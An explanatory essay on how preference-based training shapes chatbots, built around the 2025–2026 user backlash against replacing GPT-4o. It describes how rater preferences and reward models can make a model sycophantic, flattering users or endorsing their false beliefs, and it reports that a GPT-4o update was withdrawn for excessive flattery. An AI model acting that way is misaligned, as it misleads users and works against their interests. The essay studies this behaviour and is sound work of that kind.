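# When users prefer the older AI model, and what that says about preference-based training

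## How models are trained on preferences, and four ways to read a backlash

AI chatbot companies regularly replace their models with newer ones that score higher on tests. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT, replacing GPT-4o and several other models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reported record scores in mathematics, coding and health. Many users asked for GPT-4o back anyway, and within days OpenAI agreed to restore it.

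The reaction is odd because developers train these models, in part, to give the answers that people prefer. In preference-based training, people, or a model that imitates their judgments, rate answers, and training makes the higher-rated kind more common. If users then want the previous version back, something may have gone wrong in the training or in the tests. Users may also miss something they were better off without, or they may have protested against any replacement, however good. Telling these explanations apart takes some knowledge of how ratings affect a model.

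### From ratings to a trained model

A chatbot starts out as a base model, a network that predicts how a piece of text will continue. Such a model has absorbed a great deal of information but does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) shows how a base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 continued the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then drifted to the governor of Florida and eventually the Gregorian calendar. Developers therefore train the model further on well-written examples of questions and answers. After that it can hold a conversation, and the preference stage begins.

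Preference data usually comes from pairwise comparisons, in which a person reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. Some raters are contractors who follow detailed written instructions. Others are ordinary users. ChatGPT has at times shown people two answers to the same message, and visitors to the public site Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) vote between anonymous models. Some interfaces also ask how much better the winner is. Anthropic's early raters used an eight-point scale for this, but, as Lambert recounts, the developers reduced each rating to a winner and a loser before training, which is still the most common practice. With thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, users instead rate a single answer on its own.

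Raters judge an answer against the one next to it, so the answer they prefer may not be correct. A rater who sees two wrong answers can still prefer one of them.

Nobody can pay people to rate every answer a model produces during training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict what raters would choose. It is typically a copy of the chatbot with an extra output layer that turns a prompt and an answer into one number, the score. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. If answer A has score rA and answer B has score rB, then

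P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, and exp(−1) is about 0.37, so the formula gives 1/1.37, or a 73% chance that a rater picks A. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Scores of 12 and 11 also give 73%, because only the difference matters. A score is therefore meaningful only in comparison with another score. It can show that raters would probably choose one answer over another, but not that either answer is good. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, calls the reward model "a proxy trained from comparisons" for this reason.

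Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores until the formula assigns high probability to the choices raters made. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the rater's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B, and an unexpected choice changes the scores more than an expected one. Over many comparisons, the scores settle at values that minimize the total penalty. If raters pick A over B 73 times in 100, the best-fitting difference in scores is 1, whether every rater mildly prefers A or 73 raters love A and the other 27 hate it.

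The next step is reinforcement learning. The chatbot answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. Because the reward model only approximates human judgment, developers also penalise the chatbot for moving too far from its original behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the idealised solution to this trade-off, in which the probability of each answer after training is proportional to its probability before training multiplied by exp(βr), where r is the answer's score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores.

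The push can be strong enough to turn raters' lean towards one type of answer into the model's normal behaviour. If the chatbot at first gives type A answers 20% of the time and type B answers 80% of the time, with the scores of 2 and 1 from before, type A rises to about 40% at β = 1 and 83% at β = 3. The raters' opinions are the same in both cases, with type A winning roughly three votes out of four.

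Developers no longer train only on human preferences. They also reward answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems, and use other AI models as raters. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's reward signals are based on several considerations, including correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the answers. The company has to choose how much weight to give each one. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used that score as a reward signal in training, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). It therefore trained the model partly against something that raters may well like.

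### Tests before release

The same kinds of measurement return when a developer decides whether to release a model. In its account of May 2025, OpenAI described four:

- Offline evaluations run the model on fixed sets of prompts covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality.
- Experienced staff talk to it at length, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks".
- Safety evaluations look mostly for help given to malicious users and for bad answers in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide.
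- An A/B test gives the new version to a small number of users. OpenAI then looks at their thumbs ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons, and how they use the product.

Only the A/B test involves people using the model for their own purposes, and two of its three measures are reactions to individual answers. Thumbs-up ratings won't reflect a quality that takes weeks to notice. Usage patterns might, if the test runs long enough and the company interprets them correctly (heavier use could mean a better model or a more flattering one). In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update for excessive flattery, although its A/B test results had looked fine.

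### Sycophancy, and why ratings can reward it

Sycophancy here means agreeing with, flattering or validating the user at the expense of accuracy or of the user's interests. Research definitions vary in breadth. Shapira and colleagues study only cases where a model endorses a false belief that the user has signalled, while other researchers include empty praise and uncritical moral support. Any definition needs the condition about expense, because a model that agrees with a correct sum is right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) make the same point about feelings in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, arguing that some experiences warrant acknowledgment and that a model that offers it has done nothing wrong. Much of the argument over GPT-4o is about this distinction, because warmth and flattery can look alike from outside.

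Raters have ordinary reasons to favour the sycophantic answer. Support is more pleasant to read than correction. A rater who shares the user's mistake will also think the answer that agrees is the accurate one, which is most likely when users rate replies to their own messages. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such ratings produce more sycophantic models than ratings by independent people. Checking facts also takes effort. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, notes that raters work under instructions and time pressure, and may reward a confident answer that is wrong. OpenAI has acknowledged that feedback from its own users can favour more agreeable replies. Training can then magnify any existing bias. If type A in the example above is flattery, a model that flattered one time in five ends up flattering more than four times in five.

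The measured lean toward agreement is smaller than the mechanism might suggest. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a team at Meta, used an AI grader to measure how much the preferred and rejected answers agreed with the user in three public collections of human comparisons. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of judgments by paid crowdworkers, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points for votes on Chatbot Arena and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a collection from raters in five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three, and many of the positive gaps came from cases where the user was right and the answer should have agreed.

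However, the averages hide some bad results. When users made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. This difference fits the conjecture about people rating replies to their own messages, since Arena voters are real users of the site, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to settle whether the conjecture is right.

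Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on factual questions in which the user pressed a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that went along with the error and 64 that corrected it, and had the reward models score them all. On 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. The researchers then picked the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger batches, which is a simple way of optimizing harder. Sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing replies had scored higher and fell on the rest. So preference-based training does not have to make a model sycophantic, but it can when the reward model scores agreement above correction.

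### Four readings of a backlash

When users demand an old model back, the simplest reading is **real regression**, meaning the new model is worse at something they have good reason to value. In that case, people should pick the old model in blind tests, where they don't know which model wrote which answer, and the old model should do better on the tasks they bring to it. High benchmark scores do not rule this out. OpenAI ran its launch evaluations of GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, which it said was the upper bound of what a ChatGPT user might experience. In ordinary use, a router passed most questions to a faster model, which the system card lists as the successor to GPT-4o, so someone who missed GPT-4o was mostly comparing it with that faster model. Benchmarks may also leave out what the person cared about, such as the voice of a story or tact in a hard conversation. If GPT-4o was better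 at appropriate warmth, losing that warmth is also a real regression.

**Sycophancy withdrawal** is the reading that users miss flattery and validation which the new model gives less of. Like real regression, it predicts that users like the old model more and would probably prefer it in a blind test. Unlike real regression, it predicts that the old model should be less accurate or leave its users worse off. OpenAI's figures make this reading plausible. It reported that sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to under 6% on prompts designed to draw out sycophancy, and that in early A/B tests their prevalence fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. The faster GPT-5 model also gave 44% fewer replies containing a major factual error than GPT-4o did. OpenAI said at launch that cutting sycophancy can reduce user satisfaction. None of this establishes that the protesters had been getting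 the flattery, or that they wanted it back.

A **short-exposure artifact** is a testing fault in which brief comparisons favour one model but longer use reverses the preference. If this explains a backlash, the new model should win short blind tests but lose after people have used it for some weeks. This is plausible, since Lambert describes preference data as capturing a broad and diverse function "via extremely limited interactions". For example, users may like a clever turn of phrase at first but find it irritating after seeing it many times.

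This reading is harder to apply to GPT-5. The usual worry is that brief tests overrate flattery, but GPT-5 was less flattering than GPT-4o, so brief tests would have to have overrated it for some other quality, such as polish or thoroughness. The timing is also a problem. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) reports that thousands of users were posting protests within hours of the change, when nobody outside the early tests had spent weeks with GPT-5. These users had spent months with GPT-4o and may have quickly noticed differences that a newcomer would miss. Still, if long use of the new model is what sours people on it, complaints should build up gradually.

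On the remaining reading, **loss of choice**, users object to the forced change and the broken habit, and would object even if the new model were as good or better. Lai draws on reactance theory from psychology, which holds that when someone openly takes a freedom away from people, they resist and try to get it back. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a similar pattern in software, recalling that the Google Docs team added features slowly because "users hate change". Attachment to a particular model also fits this reading, to the extent that people grieve for what is familiar whatever its merits. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), which compares GPT models on psychological safety, suggests that the GPT-4o protest was grief at a replacement rather than a rational assessment of lost capability.

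If the backlash is about loss of choice, users should show no preference between the models in a blind test, and the protest should fade when the old model returns or enough time passes. But bringing back the old model would calm people under any of the four readings, because anyone who prefers it for any reason could then use it. A better test is whether people use the old model once it returns. Those who wanted the choice may be content just to have it, whereas those who found the new model worse should switch back and stay. Protest that fades while the old model is still unavailable would also favour loss of choice, as long as the company hasn't improved the new model in the meantime.

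| Reading | Brief blind test | Further evidence | Course of the protest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real regression | Old model wins | Old model does better on users' tasks | Lasts until the new model improves; users given the old model go back to it |
| Sycophancy withdrawal | Old model wins | Old model is less accurate or worse for the user | Lasts while users miss the validation; users given the old model go back to it |
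| Short-exposure artifact | New model wins | Old model wins after weeks of use | Builds up as people use the new model |
| Loss of choice | No difference | No difference on tasks or after long use | Fades when the option returns or time passes |

More than one of these readings can be true at once, for different users or even for the same one. A novelist may have lost a better collaborator while another user lost a flatterer, and both may resent not being asked. Public complaints look mixed. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, analysed 668,000 Reddit posts about AI systems and compared the periods before and after each major release. Around the release of GPT-5, the share of negative posts rose by 10.3 percentage points, and complaints about a forced upgrade and about declining performance both increased. Sentiment partly recovered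 around the next release, GPT-5.1, perhaps because people had got used to the change or because the product had improved.

The mixture also limits what an overall test result can show. If nine in ten users choose the new model's answers 60% of the time, and the other one in ten chooses the old model's answers 90% of the time, the new model wins 55% of the pooled votes. A reward model fitted to those votes would score the new model's answers about 0.2 points higher for everybody, and the developer would have a sound statistical case for the replacement. Platformer reported that ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users at the time, so one in ten would be 70 million people.

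## The GPT-4o protest and what the protesters said

### Removal, return and retirement

GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024. Wu (2026) reports in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that it remained the default for 451 days, the longest of any model since the original ChatGPT. Someone who started using ChatGPT during that period and kept the default settings probably talked mostly to GPT-4o.

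On 7 August 2025, GPT-4o disappeared from ChatGPT without warning. The software developer Willison (2025) quoted OpenAI's release notes in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*. Under those notes, an account would lose eight older models as soon as it received GPT-5, and old conversations would reopen in the closest GPT-5 equivalent. OpenAI wanted to remove the model picker, a menu so confusing that many people had stayed on the default model and missed a year of improvements. Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API, which lets other software call OpenAI's models. Wu notes that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch broadcast.

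One Reddit post, which Platformer quoted, drew 10,000 upvotes. Its writer accused OpenAI of a "bait-and-switch" and said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. On 8 August Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Reddit users that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers and that the company would "watch usage" to decide how long to keep it. By 12 August all paying users, but not free users, had it in their menus again, and Altman had promised "plenty of notice" before any later removal.

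A second dispute began in September. OpenAI announced on 2 September that it would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". On 27 September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch models partway through a conversation on a sensitive or emotional topic. A subscriber who selected GPT-4o could now get an answer from another model on the very subjects for which many protesters valued GPT-4o. The movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) also alleges that the router reacted to any personal language, not only to signs of distress. The movement also reports that Altman said in a livestream on 29 October that OpenAI had "no plans to sunset 4o".

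Three months later, on 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Subscribers had understood plenty of notice to mean more than fifteen days. Some of those quoted by TechRadar proposed new petitions, since petitions had seemed to work in August 2025, and others said they would cancel. OpenAI retired the model anyway, and on 17 February it also removed the API version that corresponded to ChatGPT's GPT-4o. As of August 2026, the newest fixed version still available through the API dated from November 2024. Outside researchers can therefore no longer run the model that people were protesting about, only an earlier version.

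According to Wu's daily counts, posts with the hashtag #keep4o surged in August 2025 and rose even higher around the final retirement. Six months with the newer models evidently had not changed the minds of the people still posting, which suggests that their August protest was more than shock at a sudden change. But by then the movement was organised, with a press office of sorts and a planned "cancellation strike", so the higher count may partly reflect coordinated posting.

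### How many people still used it

OpenAI said it was retiring GPT-4o because it had improved the personality and creative abilities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in response to the complaints, and because GPT-5.2 now accounted for most usage. The company said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Fortune* and other reporters repeated the figure, which is harder to interpret than it looks, though it makes the protesters seem like a very small group.

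OpenAI did not say whom it counted as a user. The movement assumes about 800 million users, so 0.1% would be 800,000 people. Based on the 700 million weekly users of August 2025, it would be 700,000. If OpenAI counted only the people who opened ChatGPT on a given day, the number is smaller, though probably still in the hundreds of thousands.

The movement's main objection is that most of those 800 million users could not have chosen GPT-4o, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers. That is a fair complaint. If, for illustration, one user in twenty paid, then 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the option. OpenAI has not published the share of paying users who chose GPT-4o, which would be a better measure of demand for it.

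Even that share would understate the preference somewhat, because eligible users had to pick GPT-4o from a menu, while GPT-5.2 was the default. Someone who used GPT-4o once a week for fiction would be missing from the count on most days, and anyone who had cancelled over the routing would be missing altogether. Before August, however, the default favored GPT-4o. If Willison is right that many people used it because they never opened the menu, neither its huge audience in July 2025 nor its small one in January 2026 is a good measure of how much users liked it.

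Even with those caveats, the figure helps distinguish between the four readings, since real regression and sycophancy withdrawal would both lead people to return to the old model for good. Most people who could return to GPT-4o did not make it their daily model, which is evidence against the idea that paying users in general found its successors worse, at least after OpenAI had adjusted them. Yet hundreds of thousands of people may have kept selecting it every day for months, which loss of choice alone would not explain. They may have found it better or more flattering, or they may have kept using it out of habit.

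### What the posts were about

Lai collected the 1,482 public English-language posts, from 381 accounts, that carried #keep4o on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two people read every post and marked which of ten categories applied. About 13% of the posts expressed what Lai calls instrumental dependency, or relying on GPT-4o as a tool for work and other tasks. About 27% expressed relational attachment, in which the writer treated the model as a companion, and 6% expressed both.

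One protester described GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and its sudden loss as a huge blow. Another, who had named the model Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Several complained about the new model's manner as much as its ability, including one who didn't care if it was smarter because "a lot of smart people are assholes."

Most of the 13% comes from a category that Lai labels personal relevance, which applied to 143 posts and covers users who felt more confident, validated or understood. Only 55 posts, or 3.7% of the total, concerned productivity or handing over tasks. Feeling validated is not much like depending on a tool for one's job, and users could miss it under either real regression or sycophancy withdrawal. Lai also lists "reverse tool perception", seeing the model as more than a tool, among the signs of attachment, but that category alone applied to 33% of posts,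 so the 27% figure must leave it out. In this sample, attachment outweighed work by more than the gap between the two headline figures.

None of the ten categories covers a plain complaint that GPT-5 gave worse answers or that OpenAI had taken a choice away, and 59% of posts fit no category. Lai quotes both kinds of complaint at length but did not count those about worse answers.

For the second, Lai used one word list to grade each post from 0 to 3 for how strongly it described a loss of choice, and another to find the language of rights, such as consent and a say in decisions. Rights language appeared in 14.9% of posts graded 0 or 1, 14.6% of the 41 posts graded 2, and 51.6% of the 31 posts graded 3, which used words like "forced" or "imposed". The language of grief and friendship showed no such rise.

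This is the best evidence from the posts for the loss-of-choice reading, but it is weak. The jump comes from 16 posts, and a handful of people could have produced it, since ten accounts wrote 28% of the whole collection. A person who writes that OpenAI forced a change on them is also already close to writing about rights. Lai treats the pattern as only a suggestive association. The movement was less careful and cited the study as proof that taking away people's choice doubles their chance of joining "the collective resistance". Everyone in the study had already joined by posting under the protest's hashtag, so we cannot tell from Lai's numbers what made them do it.

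*The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from 8 and 9 August, over 90% of them from X. Attachment was the main content of 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. Naito attributes the gap to a Japanese tendency to see the self as bound up with others. Posting style could also explain some of the gap, since nearly a third of the English posts went into a leftover category of mostly memes and in-jokes. Naito and a GPT-5 model coded the posts. Naito settled disagreements and assigned ambiguous posts to the category with the stronger emotional tone, which will have raised the attachment figures. Only six of the 150 posts compared the performance of GPT-4o and GPT-5.

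Lai and Naito both studied the first days, when people were reacting to the sudden loss of GPT-4o. Wu's collection is far larger and runs from August 2025 to March 2026, with 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller model in the same family, to sort the posts according to Wu's written definitions. It classified 57,419 of them and set aside the rest as too unclear.

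The most common main theme was how OpenAI had handled the matter and whether users could trust it, at 15.3% of classifiable posts. Experiences with GPT-4o came next at 14.9%, followed by campaigning (10.9%), user rights and AI governance (9.7%), the model's distinctive qualities (9.5%), routing and other interference with its behaviour (7.9%) and the arrangements for replacing it (6.7%). Alternatives to GPT-4o were the main theme of 2.3% of posts, and 22.8% had no clear main theme.

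Around 40% of the classifiable posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or for objecting to the changes, and most of these counted towards two reasons.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust and a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| Style of interaction and quality of replies | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and the legitimacy of the decision | 29.2% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
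| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25.2% |
| Personal support and a history of working together | 11.4% |

No single reason accounts for a majority, and individual posts also combined reasons. Of those that mentioned personal support and a history of working together, 63% also mentioned trust or a relationship, so dividing protesters into people who worked with GPT-4o and people who loved it would be artificial. Nearly half of the classifiable posts made a specific demand. The most common demand in those posts was for OpenAI to explain itself and take responsibility (46%), followed by restoring or keeping access (42%), ending routing and similar interventions (about 21%), and giving users more control over which model they used (20%).

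Wu's categories cannot show whether users were objecting to a real regression or to the loss of sycophancy. "Style of interaction and quality of replies" includes naturalness, grasp of context and empathy, and a user might see any of these in either good judgment or constant agreement. The percentages are also provisional. So far, Wu has checked only the coding of reasons, by having one person and five AI models recode 200 posts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the person's agreement with the majority of models ranged from 0.52 to 0.80 across the six reasons in the table.

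In May 2026 the #Keep4o Community (2026) published a case file for restoring the model. Like Wu's study, it relied on an analysis of 61,846 posts from the same months, sorted by theme, reason and claim. The two analyses evidently share a collection, so they don't count as separate evidence, and their results differ. The campaigners reported 4,951 posts that gave a trusted relationship as a reason, against Wu's 8,403 for the nearest category, and 2,551 on the failure of substitutes, against 6,448. Relationships top the list in both analyses, which is somewhat reassuring, but more detailed findings depend heavily on how the coders defined the categories.

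The posts are good evidence of the kinds of grievance people had. Complaints about lost companionship, poorer creative work, interrupted routines and not having a say appear in several languages and on several sites. But the posts can't show how common any of these complaints were among ChatGPT users. Wu's 6,270 accounts, which posted ten times each on average, equal about nine per million of the 700 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in August 2025. People who were content with GPT-5 had no reason to use a hashtag for bringing back GPT-4o, while many who disliked GPT-5 probably complained in private or not at all. Rahimzadeh and colleagues, who did not rely on a protest hashtag, also found more complaints on Reddit around GPT-5's release, but people who post about AI on Reddit aren't typical users either.

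The posts also cannot establish whether GPT-5 was worse. Its critics knew which model they were using, and many had heard that it was colder before they tried it. *Your 5 is Not My 4o* (Lin, 2025) describes Reddit users who posted screenshots of both models' replies to show that GPT-4o had understood a request better, but users post the comparisons that support their view. Determining which model was better requires tests and blind votes, and even these can miss what mattered to users. In a comment that Willison reproduced, one Reddit user described relying on GPT-4o for creative collaboration, emotional nuance and roleplay, and wrote that "not all of us need a pro coding model." Willison, who mostly used ChatGPT for research and coding, replied, "Emotional nuance is not a characteristic I would know how to test!"

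### The objection to being explained away

Many protesters came to resent the explanations of their protest almost as much as the loss of the model. Lin recounts that in an interview on 8 August, Altman described the resistance as a wish for a "yes man". A few days later Altman conceded that it had been a mistake to suddenly remove models people depended on in their workflows, but he continued to warn about delusion and self-destructive use. Defenders of GPT-5 on Reddit more bluntly described its critics as people who used ChatGPT for conversation instead of real work, or as "so lonely and unloved they turn to AI for companionship". In November a member of OpenAI's technical staff wrote that GPT-4o was "an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon."

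Some of the harshest coverage was sympathetic to the users. A writer at Gizmodo found it hard to see the affair as anything but "an exploitation of vulnerable people". The protesters felt that this coverage, too, failed to listen to them. They argued that GPT-4o served many of them "not as a source of sycophancy, but as a cognitive bridge", particularly autistic people and others who find ordinary communication difficult. They pointed out that OpenAI had advertised the model's companionable side in 2024, when Altman promoted it with a tweet reading "her", and only later began calling attachment unhealthy. A petition titled *Destigmatize “AI Psychosis” Narrative & Delegitimize Its Moral Panic* similarly accused critics of turning people's attachment into a syndrome. In Wu's collection, 3,563 posts, or 13% of those with a specific demand, objected to this kind of stigma.

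The protesters are right that a person's reasons for caring about a model don't settle whether the model was good. A lonely user can still be right that the new version writes duller stories. Lin found that many critics were complaining about weak answers and the loss of control over which model they used, and that Altman and GPT-5's supporters tended to treat these complaints as disguised attachment. OpenAI's January 2026 explanation was more generous than Altman's first reaction. The company said it restored GPT-4o because some Plus and Pro subscribers needed more time to switch models for uses such as creative ideation, and because they preferred its conversational style and warmth.

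The movement's evidence that GPT-4o did people good is much weaker than its complaint about being dismissed. The evidence comes from more than a thousand testimonials, one of which credits GPT-4o with ending five years of irritable bowel syndrome in two weeks, and from a survey run by campaigners, which had 604 respondents by February 2026. In the survey, 75% of users reported more human connection, and among those who used GPT-4o as an accessibility aid, 47% said their therapists viewed it favourably. Respondents said none of the newer models met their needs. But the people who missed GPT-4o most were the most likely to answer such a survey, and it had no comparison group.

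Better sampling would not fully solve this, because a flattered user may also feel understood. A user who got help from GPT-4o in thinking through a decision could sincerely write the same grateful testimonial as one it encouraged in a bad decision. A researcher would need to see the conversations, or know how the decisions turned out, to tell the two apart.

Many users had spent months with GPT-4o, had named it, and felt that it had learned their way of talking. Lin argues that even a fresh copy of GPT-4o would not have been a substitute, because these users valued the history they had built up with the original. If Lin is right, no comparison of the models' answers would capture everything they lost.

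### Protests over later models

Users also objected when later models were replaced, which is evidence against the idea that the protest was about GPT-4o's unusual warmth. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and users were complaining within a day. TechRadar's *ChatGPT 5.2 branded a ‘step backwards’ by disappointed early users* (2025) quoted one popular comment: "Too corporate, too 'safe'. A step backwards from 5.1." GPT-5.1 was only a month old, and the #keep4o movement would later describe it as colder and more "managed" than GPT-4o. The commenters and the campaigners may have been different people, though, and a user who found each model a little colder than the last could consistently hold both opinions.

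Complaints about GPT-5.5 had less to do with tone. OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model, then about six months old, from ChatGPT, its workplace edition and the coding tool Codex on 14 October 2026, with no way to keep it. The complaints in 凤凰网's Chinese article *永别了，GPT-5.5* ("Farewell, GPT-5.5", 2026) are about being forced to switch and about cost. Newer models generate more reasoning text before they answer, so being moved off a cheaper older model can raise a user's bill, which is a real loss even if every answer from the new model is better.

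The next protest came in November, when OpenAI set 23 December 2026 as the retirement date for GPT-5.6 and made GPT-6.2 Sol the default. Users on X objected to losing a favourite model, according to *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto* (Qué!, 2026). *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reported that fans considered the replacement inferior, and quoted the reaction "this is painful". Users had protested the loss of GPT-4o in similar words, but this time they had about four weeks' notice.

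An explanation based on flattery does not fit GPT-5.6 well. In August, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) had announced an update to make the model more reliable with facts and more focused in its answers. The Japanese version, *ChatGPT の GPT‑5.6 Sol を改善し、無料ユーザーの利用機会を拡大* (2026), also lists useful corrections when merely agreeing would not help the user. OpenAI was not marketing the model as one that told people what they wanted to hear, though a company's description of its product is not a measurement, and people may still have found GPT-5.6 warm.

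Users had complained about GPT-5.6, too. In an August thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Why is GPT-5.6 failing long-context tasks?*, one user suspected that the version they were getting could not have produced the published benchmark results. Three months later, other users were mourning the model. Loss of choice would explain this, but GPT-6.2 may also be worse at something GPT-5.6's fans cared about. The news reports don't give enough detail to tell, and they don't show that the protest was large. OpenAI said a billion people a week were using ChatGPT in August 2026, so if one user in a million posted a complaint, there would be a thousand complaints to quote.

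## Tests of whether the newer model was worse

Before the protest began, OpenAI had compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o on measures that don't depend on which model people like, such as how often each one flatters the user or gets a fact wrong. GPT-5 did better on most of them. These results count against the view that GPT-5 was actually worse, but they don't refute it, because GPT-5 could have been worse in ways OpenAI hadn't tested.

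### What OpenAI measured

When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it announced a fall in sycophancy, which it had measured on a fixed set of messages that resembled real ChatGPT traffic. In the system card, OpenAI reported that the faster GPT-5 model scored about a third as high as GPT-4o for sycophancy, and that the slower reasoning model scored slightly lower than the faster one.

The result may slightly overstate GPT-5's improvement. OpenAI used a sycophancy score to train GPT-5, and if the same grader produced the test results, GPT-5 may have learned to avoid only the kinds of flattery that the grader recognises. However, human evaluators at the data company Surge AI also found less sycophancy in GPT-5. They flagged sycophancy 2% of the time for GPT-5, compared with 9% for GPT-4o.

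The figures from the A/B tests are harder to interpret because OpenAI published the percentage falls but not the starting rates. The 75% fall among paying users would change how ChatGPT felt to use if GPT-4o had flattered them in one reply out of ten, but most of them would never notice it if the rate had been one in 500.

GPT-5's tone also changed. OpenAI's launch post, quoted by Dataconomy (2025), described the model as less effusively agreeable. After users complained that it was cold, OpenAI made it use phrases like "good question" and "great start" more often. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*, OpenAI found no increase in flattery in its internal tests. This suggests that some of the missing warmth was not sycophancy, by OpenAI's own measure. However, telling people they have asked a good question is arguably flattery, and the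 tests may have been lenient.

GPT-5 was also more accurate, though the size of the gain depends on the test. For the system card, OpenAI used an AI grader with web access to check replies to typical ChatGPT prompts. The share of factual claims that contained errors was 26% lower for the faster GPT-5 model than for GPT-4o. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions answered without web access, GPT-5 got 46% right and GPT-4o got 44%. On the hardest part of HealthBench, a test built from health conversations, GPT-5 scored 25.5% and GPT-4o scored zero.

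OpenAI found some regressions. On deliberately difficult prompts, the faster GPT-5 model broke the rules on threatening hate speech and exploitative sexual content more often than GPT-4o did, although OpenAI's reviewers judged the sexual content low in severity. It was also worse at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. These regressions have little to do with what the protesters said they missed. OpenAI listed writing among the skills it had improved, but fact-checks and health benchmarks can't establish whether GPT-5 was a duller partner for a novelist.

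### A test of lost empathy

In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Michael and Anastasia Keeman tested the protesters' best-known complaint, that newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. They expected the protesters to be right.

A clinical psychologist wrote scripts for 14 conversations. Eight concerned mental health, including grief, panic attacks and suicidal thoughts, and in the other six the user treated the AI as a companion. Each script had ten user messages, in which the user disclosed a problem, then pressed for advice, grew more attached or distressed, and reached some kind of resolution. The Keemans ran every script five times on each of three OpenAI models, producing 2,100 replies. They instructed all three models to be "warm, helpful, and honest about your limitations". An AI judge read each reply along with the conversation so far and scored it from 1 to 10 on six qualities.

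One of the three models, o4-mini, was included only because a configuration error substituted it for GPT-4o in the first run. The other two matter more here, but the p-values below are for all three together. A p-value is the probability of seeing differences at least as large as those observed if the models were the same.

| Quality | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.83 | 0.115 |
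| Crisis detection | 8.41 | 9.20 | 0.001 |
| Advice safety | 9.70 | 9.28 | under 0.001 |
| Reliability | 8.93 | 8.67 | 0.016 |
| Consistency | 9.70 | 9.66 | 0.142 |
| Keeping boundaries | 9.91 | 9.89 | 0.062 |

Crisis detection means recognising signs of danger and responding appropriately. Advice safety means avoiding harmful advice and leaving clinical questions to clinicians. The gaps between the models were much wider in some conversations than on average. In a script about a 17-year-old who self-harms, GPT-4o's crisis-detection score dropped to 3.6 in the second and third replies, while GPT-5-mini's never went below 7.8. In a script about a lonely retiree who was becoming dependent on the AI, GPT-4o's score fell from 10 to 4 by the eighth reply. But GPT-4o did better on advice safety in the panic-attack script, scoring 9.68 to GPT-5-mini's 7.64.

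If the scores are right, the newer model was better at detecting when someone was in danger but more likely to give advice it should have left to a professional. The sycophancy-withdrawal reading predicts that the old model served its users less well than they thought. The crisis result gives some support to this reading, but the advice result is evidence against it.

The Keemans conclude that the protest was "misdiagnosed" because empathy had not changed. A p-value of 0.115 doesn't establish that, since failing to find a difference is not the same as showing that there is none. It is more useful to ask how large a difference the data leave room for. Each model had 70 conversations, and the empathy scores had standard deviations of 0.73 for GPT-4o and 0.63 for GPT-5-mini. The standard error of the difference is therefore

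√(0.73²/70 + 0.63²/70) ≈ 0.12

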